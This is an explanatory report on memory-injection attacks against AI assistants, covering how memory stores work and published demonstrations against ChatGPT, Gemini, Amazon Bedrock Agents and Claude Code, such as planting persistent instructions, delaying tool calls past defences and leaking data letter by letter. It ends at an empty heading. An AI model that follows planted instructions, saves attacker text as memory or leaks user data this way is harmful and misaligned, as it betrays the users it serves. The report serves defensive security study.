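# Memory-injection attacks on AI assistants as evidence of lasting behavioural change

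## How does an assistant's memory work, and how can an outsider write to it?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model combined with ordinary software. Many assistants now keep notes between conversations, so a user who mentions a peanut allergy in March doesn't have to mention it again in June. In a memory-injection attack, an outsider without access to the user's account gets text of their choosing into those notes. Many papers call this memory poisoning. Because the notes reappear in later conversations, when the outsider is no longer involved, these attacks are useful evidence about how long injected content affects what an assistant does and whether it changes the assistant's goals or only its actions.

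A language model's learned knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and conversations do not change them. (A company may use old chats to train a later model, but that is separate from memory.) The model also works from a context window, which is the text it processes while producing a reply, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages and any documents or web pages. Each session, meaning one conversation or task, starts with a fresh context window. Memory is text that software saved earlier and now puts back into that window. OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the documentation of an open-source agent that keeps its notes in plain text files, states that "there is no hidden state".

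Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a bigger context window helps a model recall things within a session, but nothing in it carries over to the next one automatically. Keeping information between sessions requires a memory store, which may be a folder of files, a list attached to an account, or a database.

### Who writes the notes

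In one common design, the model writes its own notes by calling a tool. A current example is Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a feature for developers who build on Claude. The developer's software gives Claude a directory of files and commands for viewing, creating, editing and deleting them. If a user wants help answering a customer's complaint, Claude first uses a command to view the directory, and the software returns a listing. Claude then requests a file that looks relevant, and the software adds its contents to the context window. To save a note, Claude produces a command with a file name and some text, and the software carries it out. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, also wrote notes during the conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something.

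The alternative is a separate memory manager, which extracts notes from the conversation. Mem0, an open-source system also available as a hosted service, uses a language model to pick out facts, decisions and preferences worth keeping. In the original design, which Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) described in *Mem0*, the manager then compared each new fact with similar stored ones and decided how to handle the overlap. According to the current documentation, the system now adds new memories without overwriting or deleting old ones. This matters when cleaning up after an attack, because a later correction is stored alongside the false record instead of replacing it.

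ChatGPT has been moving from the first design towards the second. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement, describes a background process that reads past chats and synthesises a memory from them. OpenAI introduced this process in 2025 to supplement the saved list and rebuilt the memory system around it in 2026, though some users can still switch back to the list. So a 2024 finding about ChatGPT's memory may concern a system that a given user no longer has.

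Which component writes to memory also affects what can stop a bad note. A model with a memory tool can decline to save something while the suspicious document is still in view. A separate memory manager often runs later. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) notes that the system has already taken in the hostile content by then.

### How the notes come back

The simplest way to load memories is to put all of them into every session. OpenClaw does this with its main long-term file, according to a July 2026 copy of its documentation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads an index file with one line per memory at the start of every conversation, up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. The longer notes are in separate files, which the model opens when it needs them.

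When a store holds thousands of memories, the software must select which ones to retrieve. Mem0's *Search Memory* describes the usual method, search by similarity. Software converts each memory and the user's question into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with related meanings. It then ranks the memories by their cosine similarity to the question. The cosine similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* is *a·b* / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The developer sets how many memories come back and how similar they must be. Mem0's open-source version can also add keyword matches and shared names to the score.

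Another model can instead choose which memories to use. OpenClaw's *Active memory* is an optional plugin that runs a small sub-agent before the main reply. The sub-agent reads the latest message (or more of the conversation, if the user configures it that way), searches the memory store, and returns either a short summary or the word NONE. OpenClaw then places any summary in a hidden part of the prompt, under a label warning the main model not to treat it as instructions.

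Under the first method, a planted record about shoes is in the context window even while the user does their taxes, but under the other two it probably is not.

### Indirect prompt injection

An outsider cannot issue memory commands directly, but they can put instructions in something the assistant will later read on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. If the assistant follows those instructions as though the user had given them, this is called indirect prompt injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats that line as an instruction, although the recruiter meant the whole CV as data.

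Databases long had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the surname separately, so that the database engine never interprets the surname as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and all it does is predict the next token from everything so far. Developers can put markers around untrusted text or train the model to favour the developer's instructions. Both help, but the underlying mechanism still does not distinguish instructions from data. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate the problem as they can with SQL injection, and should plan to limit the damage.

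In memory injection, the hidden instruction asks the assistant to save something. Soon after ChatGPT's memory feature appeared, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a 2024 post on a security blog, showed that documents and images could make it save memories this way. Pulipaka and colleagues distinguish the payload, which is the text that induces the write, from the record it leaves behind. The payload can be strange and pushy, but it disappears with the document, and the record that stays may be a bland sentence about the user's tastes.

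The record does not have to be an instruction, either. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine a documentation page that falsely names an attacker's server as the official download site for some software. An agent reads the page, saves the claim as an installation note, and recommends the server weeks later. The agent is mistaken about whose claim it is relying on. Because the page needs no command, a filter that looks for commands would have nothing to detect.

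### Write, retrieval, use

Getting a record into the store is only the start. The notation of Pulipaka and colleagues makes the rest easy to follow. Let *M* be the memory store and *U* the user's input in the first session, made up of a request *q* and a document *d*. A writing mechanism *W* decides what to save, which gives an updated store *M′*:

*M′* = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

In a later session the user enters something new, *U′*. A retrieval mechanism *R* picks memories from the store, and the model *G* generates a reply *y* from the new input and those memories together:

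*y* = *G*(*U′*, *R*(*U′*, *M′*))

(The union sign is a simplification. It fits a store that only ever adds, like the current Mem0, better than one that rewrites its own entries.)

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that reviews walking boots. Someone working for Northfell, a fictional boot company, has hidden text in the page to plant a false note that this user prefers Northfell boots. The summary is fine and the user notices nothing, but the memory manager saves a note that the user likes Northfell footwear for hiking. The write stage has succeeded because the wording has changed but the meaning hasn't. It would have failed if the note had said only that the user once read about boots.

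Two weeks later, in a new session, the user asks what to pack for a weekend in the hills. The web page is not in the context window, but the request is goal-adjacent, meaning related to the subject of the planted record. In the step called retrieval, a similarity search returns the Northfell line along with a true note that the user is vegetarian. If the user had asked for help with a tax form, a goal-distant request, the search would probably not have returned the record.

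The last stage is use. The attack has worked if the packing list recommends Northfell boots, but not if it just says "sturdy boots", even though the record has passed the first two stages. Use is also fairly easy to achieve, because the reply only has to reflect the record, whereas a change in the assistant's goals would have to show up across unrelated tasks.

Failure at any stage breaks the chain, so the overall rate of success is a product:

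P(success) = P(write) × P(retrieval | write) × P(use | write and retrieval)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose Northfell makes 100 attempts. The assistant saves the record in 80 of them, 60 of those 80 records come up in the later session, and 30 of those 60 sessions end with a recommendation. The stage rates are 80%, 75% and 50%, and their product is 30%, which matches the 30 successes out of 100 attempts. Reporting only the 50% would leave out the 40 attempts that failed at the first two stages. Lin and colleagues make this point about *Hidden in Memory*, whose headline usage figures count only sessions in which the planted record was already in context.

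If a model rarely saves the planted record, an experiment that always runs the whole chain yields only a handful of cases and shows almost nothing about the later stages. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore test retrieval and use on records that they already know can be written, and report the success rate for the whole chain separately. Multiplying stage rates from different sets of records can give the wrong overall rate, because the records an assistant saves most readily may not be the ones it acts on most readily.

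The stages also interfere with one another. Zang and colleagues ran four published attacks against four open-source memory systems, using 100 test cases. When they placed the attack text directly in the store, later queries retrieved it 93.1% of the time. When the text went through the memory writer first, as it would in practice, the figure fell to 77.9%, because the writer had summarised away some of the wording that made the text easy to find. An attacker can reword the text to resemble the questions they expect the user to ask, but this reduced write success from 59.4% to 47.3%. If we multiply the two higher figures, about 55% of attempts would get through the first two stages; with the two lower figures, about 37% would. These estimates are rough because they multiply averages, but the gap between them is large enough to matter.

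Rewriting can also strengthen a record. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and the agent relied on the claim less when the researchers edited those notes.

### Two senses of "lasting"

Saying that a memory attack "persists" can mean two things. Storage persistence is how long a planted record, or a rewritten version of it, stays in the store (*M′* in the notation above). Behavioural persistence is how long that record keeps changing what the assistant says or does (*y*).

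A record can stay in the store without affecting what the assistant does. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps memory files until the user or Claude edits or deletes them. Yet an entry below the cut-off in the index does not load at the start of a session. Mem0 lets developers give a memory an expiry date, after which ordinary searches no longer return it, although a direct request by its identifier still does. OpenClaw does not automatically load files that its records mark as untrusted. In all three systems, the text remains in the store but the retrieval stage keeps it from the model. A record that does load can still have no effect at the use stage. For example, the Northfell line may load every week for a user who never buys boots again.

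The controls that users see can blur the distinction between what an assistant stores and how it behaves. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a piece of information but does not delete its source. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory that ChatGPT saved from it. A user who deletes the conversation in which they opened a hostile document may well believe they have removed the threat, while the planted record is still available to every later session.

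Lin and colleagues write that an assistant can recall a poisoned entry across an indefinite number of future sessions. This correctly describes what a memory store permits, but it is not a measurement of how long the assistant's behaviour stays changed. Measuring that would require planting a record, letting the assistant carry on with other work, and repeatedly checking whether its answers still differ from those of an assistant with a clean store.

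## What have researchers done to the memory of commercial assistants?

Security researchers have planted records in the memory of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude Code and a chatbot built on Amazon's cloud. Nearly all of this work consists of demonstrations, in which a researcher builds an attack, tries it on a test account until it works, and publishes screenshots or a video. One success proves that the attack is possible on that version of the product, but it gives little idea of how often the attack would work on other people, because researchers rarely report their failed attempts. None of the write-ups below describes going back to the account weeks later to see whether the record still had an effect. Systematic tests came later, and *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reports some of them on coding agents.

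### ChatGPT in 2024

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind Embrace The Red, published his first attacks on ChatGPT's memory in May 2024, only weeks after the feature launched. The model saved a memory by calling a tool named "bio". The software then added every saved line to the end of the system prompt, the developer's text at the start of the context window, so each new conversation contained all the saved memories. When ChatGPT saved something, it displayed a "Memory updated" notice that the user could click to see what had changed.

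Rehberger tried three ways of injecting memories into ChatGPT. He first used a Google Doc that ChatGPT could open through its link to Google Drive. He filled it with things for ChatGPT to remember, mentioned it in a chat, and found that each bullet point had become a memory. ChatGPT recalled and used these memories in a new conversation. He could add dozens of false memories at once, or delete all the user's saved memories. Instructions inside an uploaded image also worked.

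Web pages were harder to use, because ChatGPT fetched Rehberger's page but did not call the memory tool. He wondered whether OpenAI had added a firm rule in the software, such as switching off all tools once outside text enters a chat, but he then got past the defence by rewording the page. This suggested that the only obstacle was a language model's judgement. One version of the page asked for a picture as well as a memory, since ChatGPT often followed requests for pictures, and this worked "at least 2-3 times". Another version, which delayed the memory write until a later turn, was "flaky". The post doesn't give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

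In July 2024 Rehberger planted a record with a much more obvious effect, which he described in Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*. It was worded as the user's preference for getting the same maintenance notice in reply to every question. ChatGPT then answered everything with that notice, in new chats as well as the old one. To recover, the user had to find the false preference in the list of memories and delete it.

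Because every session loaded the whole list, the record affected requests far from the goal as much as those close to it. ChatGPT was following a standing instruction, although the breadth of the effect makes the change look drastic. It refused everything because of one stored sentence and recovered when the user deleted that sentence. The demonstration gives no reason to think that anything else about ChatGPT had changed.

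The most serious attack of that year combined memory with an older flaw. When a chatbot's reply includes a picture from the web, the user's app requests the picture from a server. If the picture's web address contains words from the conversation, whoever runs the server can read them. Rehberger had reported this flaw to OpenAI in April 2023. That December, OpenAI added a check called url_safe to test whether links were safe to display, but only in the web version of ChatGPT. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and the macOS and Android apps had the same flaw.

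Before ChatGPT had memory, a leak of this kind lasted for one conversation. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, published in September 2024, describes how Rehberger made the leak continuous. The victim used the macOS app to look at a hostile web page once. Text on the page caused ChatGPT to save an instruction to memory, telling it to include an invisible image in its replies with the conversation written into the image's address. After that, the app sent the attacker everything the victim typed and ChatGPT answered, including in later chats. The original text stopped working in July, but Rehberger found another version that worked.

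OpenAI fixed the leak in September, in version 1.2024.247 of the app. The fix blocked one harmful use of a planted record but left the write stage open. Rehberger stressed that a website or document could still save anything to memory, and he advised users to check their saved memories regularly. He doesn't mention any clean-up of existing records, so someone who had picked up the spyware instruction in August may have kept it after the update. ChatGPT might still have tried to follow the instruction, but the app would have prevented the leak by refusing to load the picture.

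Rehberger went further in a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, which he summarised in Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, by showing compromised ChatGPT accounts taking updated instructions from a central server. An attacker with this kind of access can decide what the assistant will do after compromising the account.

### Gemini and the delayed write

Google's Gemini generally did not call sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while processing untrusted material such as an uploaded document, a defence Rehberger had hoped to find in ChatGPT. In February 2025, he showed in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* how to get around this defence by delaying the memory write until the user's next message.

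The user uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the document causes Gemini to end the summary with an offer to say more about Einstein and an instruction to save certain facts if the user replies with a common word such as "yes" or "no". When the user says yes, Gemini is responding to the user instead of reading a document, so the restriction no longer applies, and it saves the facts as if the user had asked it to. Rehberger calls this delayed tool invocation.

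The planted facts were a false nickname, an age of 102 and a belief that the earth is flat. When Rehberger asked Gemini how old he was, it gave the stored age. Unlike the maintenance notice, such a record can go unused until someone asks a related question.

Rehberger reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024, more than a year after he had reported the underlying technique. Google classed it as an abuse risk with "low likelihood and low impact". The low likelihood rating is understandable, because the user must open a hostile document and then reply with a word that triggers the attack. Gemini also displays a notice with a link to the saved information whenever it writes to memory. The low impact rating is harder to accept, because the impact depends on what the attacker plants. A false note about someone's medication might do harm, even if a false age would not. Rehberger similarly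 argued that the effect on an individual user could be significant even if such attacks were rare. Google left open the possibility of a fix, but his post does not record one.

Other researchers later attacked Gemini without needing its memory. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (August 2025) describes hostile instructions in the titles of Google Calendar invitations. It classes the basic form of the attack as short-term poisoning, which affects a single session after the user asks about upcoming events. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025), lists permanent memory poisoning as a separate threat.

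A calendar entry can still have a lasting effect because it stays in the calendar, where Gemini may read it again. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes the persistence of one such attack as dependent on retrieval, meaning that a question about the calendar can trigger the attack again but isn't guaranteed to. Clearing Gemini's saved memories would not remove the entry. According to *Memory Poisoning in AI Agents*, a blog post by the security company Akto, Google acknowledged the findings and introduced mitigations.

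### Getting past ChatGPT's browsing model

By the end of 2024, researchers at Tenable, a security company, were looking at a stronger barrier in ChatGPT, which used a separate model to browse web pages that users asked about. They call this model SearchGPT, a name that appeared in its responses to their prompts. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories. The researchers checked this by storing a preference for emojis, which then appeared in ChatGPT's own replies but not in SearchGPT's. A hostile page could easily manipulate SearchGPT, but in theory that model had nothing worth stealing and no memory to alter.

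Tenable's *HackedGPT* explained in November 2025 that a hostile web page could make SearchGPT end its answer with instructions for ChatGPT. The answer went into the conversation, which ChatGPT read before its next reply, and ChatGPT then followed the instructions. A display bug let the researchers hide the instructions from the user. The same method could make ChatGPT update its memory.

Tenable's security advisory *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how an attacker who does not own a website could put malicious instructions in the comment section of a news site or blog and wait for someone to ask ChatGPT for a summary. The "command memories" of the title are stored instructions rather than stored facts. In the demonstration, ChatGPT saved a note that the user wanted every response to include private information in a form that would send it to the attacker.

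To get the information out, the researchers used links from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. OpenAI's url_safe check always accepted addresses at bing.com, and Bing's search results use such addresses to redirect people to other sites. The links could not be altered to carry a message, so the researchers prepared one for each letter of the alphabet and had ChatGPT spell out the information by displaying them in order. From then on, every prompt in any conversation set off a leak. *HackedGPT* describes the threat as continuing between sessions and across days, but gives no results from later days.

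Tenable also found a simpler way to deliver an instruction. A web link could open ChatGPT with a prompt already filled in, and ChatGPT would submit it automatically. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), OpenAI told Tenable on 30 April 2025 that a fix had reached all users, but Tenable found on 6 May that the problem was still there. Microsoft (2026) has since found real attempts to write to assistants' memories through such links.

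It is unclear whether OpenAI has closed the command-memories route. Tenable sent its full report on 30 December 2024, rated the flaw as medium severity, and asked for a status update six times between January and March 2025. In October 2026 the advisory still listed the flaw as unpatched, but its last dated entry is from 16 March 2025, so it may be out of date. In *HackedGPT*, Tenable said that it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the problems, but did not identify which. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, also reported that OpenAI had patched some of them.

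Tenable confirmed that several of its attacks still worked after the launch of ChatGPT 5, and it published demonstrations of the phishing, comment and search attacks on that version. Its demonstration of the memory attack used the older ChatGPT 4o, and OpenAI has since rebuilt the memory system. The published evidence therefore shows that the memory attack worked on ChatGPT 4o, but not whether it still works as of December 2026.

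### Amazon Bedrock Agents and the session summary

The attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini all made the model call a memory tool. In October 2025, two researchers at Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked Bedrock Agents, an Amazon service that companies use to build their own assistants. Bedrock Agents has a separate memory writer, a language model that summarises the conversation at the end of each session. The software adds that summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions.

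For Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, Royce Lu and Jay Chen built a travel chatbot that could book trips and read web pages. They used Amazon's Nova Premier model with the default prompts and left Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter for harmful content and prompt attacks, switched off. The victim gave the chatbot a link to a page about national parks and their nearest airports. The chatbot used the page to answer the victim's question and did nothing suspicious, because the page's hidden text was aimed at the summariser, which ran only after the session ended.

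The summariser receives the whole conversation, including the text of any web page, between a start tag and an end tag. The hidden text contained a fake end tag, then the attacker's instructions, then a fake start tag, so the instructions appeared to come from the developer. A made-up exchange after the fake start tag repeated them. Amazon's default prompt may also have helped a little, since it tells the summariser to "NEVER forget any detail from the input conversation".

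The resulting summary correctly listed what the user wanted and what the chatbot did, but it also contained a made-up topic, "validation goal", with the attacker's instructions underneath. When the victim came back several days later to book a trip, the software loaded the summary into the system instructions, so text that had come from a web page in the first session now had the authority of a system instruction. The chatbot added the attacker's steps to its plan, booked the flight correctly, and silently sent the booking details to an outside server.

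Lu and Chen describe the attack as a case of the wider problem of prompt injection, not a vulnerability in Bedrock. Amazon replied that developers can easily prevent it by turning on Guardrails with the policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 accepts that Amazon's built-in protections can stop this particular attack, but the article doesn't include a test with them on. The result therefore applies to a minimally protected agent and doesn't show how many real Bedrock agents are exposed. The article also recommends a product that Palo Alto Networks sells to stop such attacks.

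The gap of several days is the longest reported for any of these demonstrations. Bedrock lets developers keep memories for up to 365 days, but that limit only concerns how long they are stored. The article describes one later booking, so it is unclear whether the chatbot would have leaked the tenth, or whether the instruction would have survived as new summaries accumulated.

Longer periods appear in the press and in vendors' material. To explain the threat, Forcepoint, another security company, imagines an agent that recommends a fake travel-support firm a month after saving its details. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered Forcepoint's work in August 2026 under a headline about "months", though the article calls the work a threat model. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, quotes David Kasabji of the security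 firm Conscia, who predicts that an assistant may act on a planted fact weeks later.

### ZombieAgent

By September 2025 OpenAI had restricted how ChatGPT could use its memory. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat that used Connectors, a feature that linked it to services such as Gmail and GitHub. This was meant to stop a hostile email from writing a record to memory. ChatGPT also could not open an attacker's web address if the address came from memory, which should have stopped a stored record from sending data out by itself.

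Zvika Babo of the security company Radware found that the barrier between memory and Connectors worked in only one direction. A chat could not use memory after using a connector, but it could read memory first and then use a connector. A file the user shared could also still cause the assistant to write to memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the attack combined these gaps.

The user shares a malicious file with ChatGPT once, and ChatGPT saves two rules to memory. The first is to look up an email with a particular subject line whenever the user sends a message, and carry out the instructions in it. The second is to save any sensitive information the user mentions. OpenAI's restriction on web addresses from memory doesn't block these rules because they contain no addresses. The addresses are in the attacker's email, which ChatGPT fetches from the user's inbox.

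OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from adding data to the end of a web address. Babo got around this in much the same way as Tenable, by preparing a separate address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT opened these one after another to spell out the leaked data before answering the user's question. Radware also showed that an attacker could alter a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

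In ZombieAgent, the rule planted in ChatGPT's memory only points to an email, so an attacker could presumably give ChatGPT a different job by sending a new email with the same subject line, without writing to memory again. Radware did not demonstrate this. If it works, a user might see the assistant do one strange thing in March and a different one in April, and reasonably suspect that it had developed aims of its own, when it was following the same stored rule and only the emails had changed.

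Babo reported the attack on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, the company that handles such reports for OpenAI. Three days later he supplied an improved version. Radware's timeline gives a "100% success rate" for this version but not the number of attempts. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September, which gives it more independent confirmation than most of these exploits have. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, nearly twelve weeks after the first report.

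The date of OpenAI's fix is public, but neither Radware nor SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*, from January 2026, explains what OpenAI changed. It might have stopped files from writing to memory, prevented ChatGPT from using a connector after reading memory, or blocked the letter-by-letter leak. If OpenAI only blocked the leak, the two rules would remain in the memory store of anyone who shared a hostile file before December, and might still cause ChatGPT to read the attacker's emails.

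### Writing to memory without the model

An attacker can also write to a memory store without getting a model to do it. In October 2025 LayerX, a browser-security company, reported an attack on ChatGPT that uses cross-site request forgery, a much older kind of web attack. When someone logs in to a website, their browser keeps a small file called a cookie and sends it with every request to that site to identify them. If they then visit a malicious page, it can make their browser send that site a request they never intended. The browser attaches the cookie, and the site treats the request as genuine.

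LayerX used a forged request to put hidden instructions into ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT's memory is tied to the account, so the instructions were available on every device and in every browser where the user logged in. In the demonstration, the user later asked ChatGPT to write some code, and the script it produced would download more code from the attacker's server. ChatGPT included a mild warning, and LayerX says that in some cases it might block the attempt altogether. The company withheld the technical details to protect users, so outsiders cannot check the attack from its report. LayerX had told OpenAI about the problem but does not mention a fix.

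The most recent well-documented case is an attack on Claude Code that researchers at Cisco described in 2026 and that was later named MemoryTrap. It begins when a user asks Claude to set up a software project from an untrusted source. Claude offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user agrees. One package runs a script during installation, as many legitimate packages do, and the script overwrites Claude's memory files for every project on the computer.

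The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a set phrase, and Claude complied on each prompt. They then planted bad security advice, presented as a project requirement. When they asked where to store an API key, a kind of password for software, Claude recommended putting it in the shared source code and gave no warning. It also offered to create the insecure files.

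Cisco reports that the attack persisted across projects, sessions and restarts. The script also changed Claude Code's settings so that a command ran before every prompt and added its output to the context window. Another change, to the computer's configuration, turned automatic memory back on if the user had disabled it. Deleting the poisoned notes would have left both changes in place. MemoryTrap is therefore weaker evidence about memory than it first appears, because the attack persisted as much through the compromised computer as through the poisoned notes. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, one of the researchers, argues that a single poisoned memory can also spread to other users and to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts.

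Anthropic responded by removing users' memories from the system prompt in Claude Code 2.1.50. Claude Code still loads its memory index, but Cisco says the notes no longer have the same authority over the model's core instructions. Anthropic also told the researchers that it fully trusts a computer's user and any script running under their account, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. This position has merit, since a malicious script with those permissions can do far worse than edit an assistant's notes.

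### A security flaw or a "model safety issue"?

When Rehberger reported in May 2024 that documents could write to ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI initially closed the report as a "model safety issue" rather than treating it as a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that an outsider who adds false records to a user's account, or deletes real ones, damages the integrity of that user's data, which is one of the basic things computer security aims to protect. He also pointed out that the damage would affect all the user's future conversations.

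Rehberger's posts don't give OpenAI's reasons for the label, but it can be defended. No part of the software was broken, and the memory tool saved what the model sent it. The weakness was the model's susceptibility to indirect prompt injection, which developers can't patch like an ordinary bug. Unit 42 reasons similarly in its description of the Bedrock attack.

Rehberger's suggested remedies are the best argument against the label, though. He proposed that ChatGPT should ask the user before saving a memory, stop calling tools automatically once outside text has entered a chat, and limit how many memories it can add at once. These are ordinary software controls that don't require a better model, and OpenAI later built one of the same general kind when it separated Connectors from memory. ZombieAgent showed that OpenAI's version had gaps, but a company can find and close gaps in a software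 control.

The classification also seems to have influenced what OpenAI repaired. In September 2024 it fixed the leak of conversations, which was clearly a security problem, but attackers could still write false memories. This is odd, since both problems involved the same planted record.

The distinction has since become less important. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, now includes memory and context poisoning in its top ten for AI agents. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by a co-lead of that entry who also worked on the Cisco research, uses MemoryTrap as an example. In March 2026 OpenAI began paying for reports of AI safety problems through a separate bounty programme. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the programme accepts issues that don't meet the criteria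 for a security vulnerability, and OpenAI's staff can move reports between the safety and security programmes.

The new programme covers attacks in which outside text takes over a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Rehberger's web-page attack of May 2024 worked two or three times, but he didn't state the number of attempts, so it is unclear whether the attack would have met this threshold.

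## Have real users been targeted?

Yes, companies have sent people links meant to write to their assistants' memories, and Microsoft has counted some of them. But no public study appears to have measured how many of the links added a record to a real user's memory store, or whether anyone later got a different answer because of such a record.

### The "Summarize with AI" button

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described a practice they call AI Recommendation Poisoning. A company adds a "Summarize with AI" button to a blog post. The button links to an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for the summary the reader wanted, then asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

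Most of the researchers' exploits relied on indirect prompt injection, but with these buttons the text arrives as the user's own message. The assistant has little reason to be suspicious, since memory features are meant to save things on request. A defence that treats outside documents with more caution than the user's messages wouldn't obviously help.

Over 60 days, the researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts written to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, not scammers, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to remember.

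Microsoft's figure of 50 is a count of prompts, so it does not measure the number of victims or how common the buttons are. One prompt might have reached ten inboxes or a hundred thousand, and the study gives no number of emails, recipients or clicks. It would also have missed buttons whose links nobody emailed.

The study shows one successful write to an assistant's memory. The researchers clicked a button on a fictional website and then found the site among the assistant's saved memories as a trusted source. Microsoft says only that the real prompts varied in effectiveness and persistence between assistants and over time. Several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in Copilot, its own assistant. The study's example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

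### Where the buttons came from

Microsoft traced the prompts to ready-made tools, including a free software package called CiteMET that adds the buttons to a website. The method dates from June 2025, when the marketer Metehan Yesilyurt published *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*. He was losing visitors from Google and wanted assistants to send him some. He called the idea "SEO for AI memory", after search engine optimisation, which means making a website rank higher in search results.

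Yesilyurt gave away a plugin and a link generator. The generator's page, *AI Share Button URL Creator*, promises to build a brand's presence "in AI memory". LLMrefs' *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* promises only that the brand will enter the user's conversation history, which happens whenever a click starts a chat. That history may still matter, since ChatGPT's newer memory system draws on past chats. According to OpenAI, if a user turns memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from old chats that are still there.

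As evidence that the method works, Yesilyurt posted screenshots of visits from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. These visits don't require any memory, because a reader who clicks the button gets a summary that may link back to the article, and following that link would count as a visit from ChatGPT. He also expected relatively few people to click. He suggested that a shop could run the buttons before Black Friday, so that its customers' assistants would already favour the brand when the sales began. This would only work if the record lasted until the sales and then changed the answers, and he doesn't report testing either.

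Many of his sample buttons only prompt the assistant for a summary or a product comparison and don't mention memory, so counting AI share buttons to update Microsoft's figure will overstate the number of memory-injection attempts.

### Attempts reported as effects

Some retellings of Microsoft's study have turned the attempts into harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs a monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-generated entry on the study. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* puts the number of companies at over 50, apparently confusing the prompts with the 31 companies behind them. It also classes the case as an incident in which harm has occurred, on the grounds that Microsoft tracked actual attempts. An attempt to change someone's recommendations isn't evidence that the recommendations changed. (The OECD does warn that entries in the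 monitor don't represent its official views.)

Digital Today's *Microsoft report warns of double-agent risks as AI agents spread*, which covers a later Microsoft publication, makes a still stronger claim. It describes a fraudulent campaign in which several attackers were "continuously manipulating" an assistant's memory. If this refers to the February findings, it goes well beyond them.

In April 2026, Google looked at prompt injection more broadly by searching Common Crawl, which archives two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers first searched for typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had Gemini classify them and then checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a small number of attempts to steal data, but no significant use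 of the more advanced attacks that security researchers had published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the absolute numbers, so the growth may be from a low base. Google had no category for memory, and its search phrases might have missed a polite request to remember a company in a button's link. Forcepoint also looked for real attacks that spring, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint did see the same templates on several websites and suspected organised tooling. Like Microsoft's study, both searches looked for planted instructions, so they don't show how many assistants followed them.

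### TrapDoor

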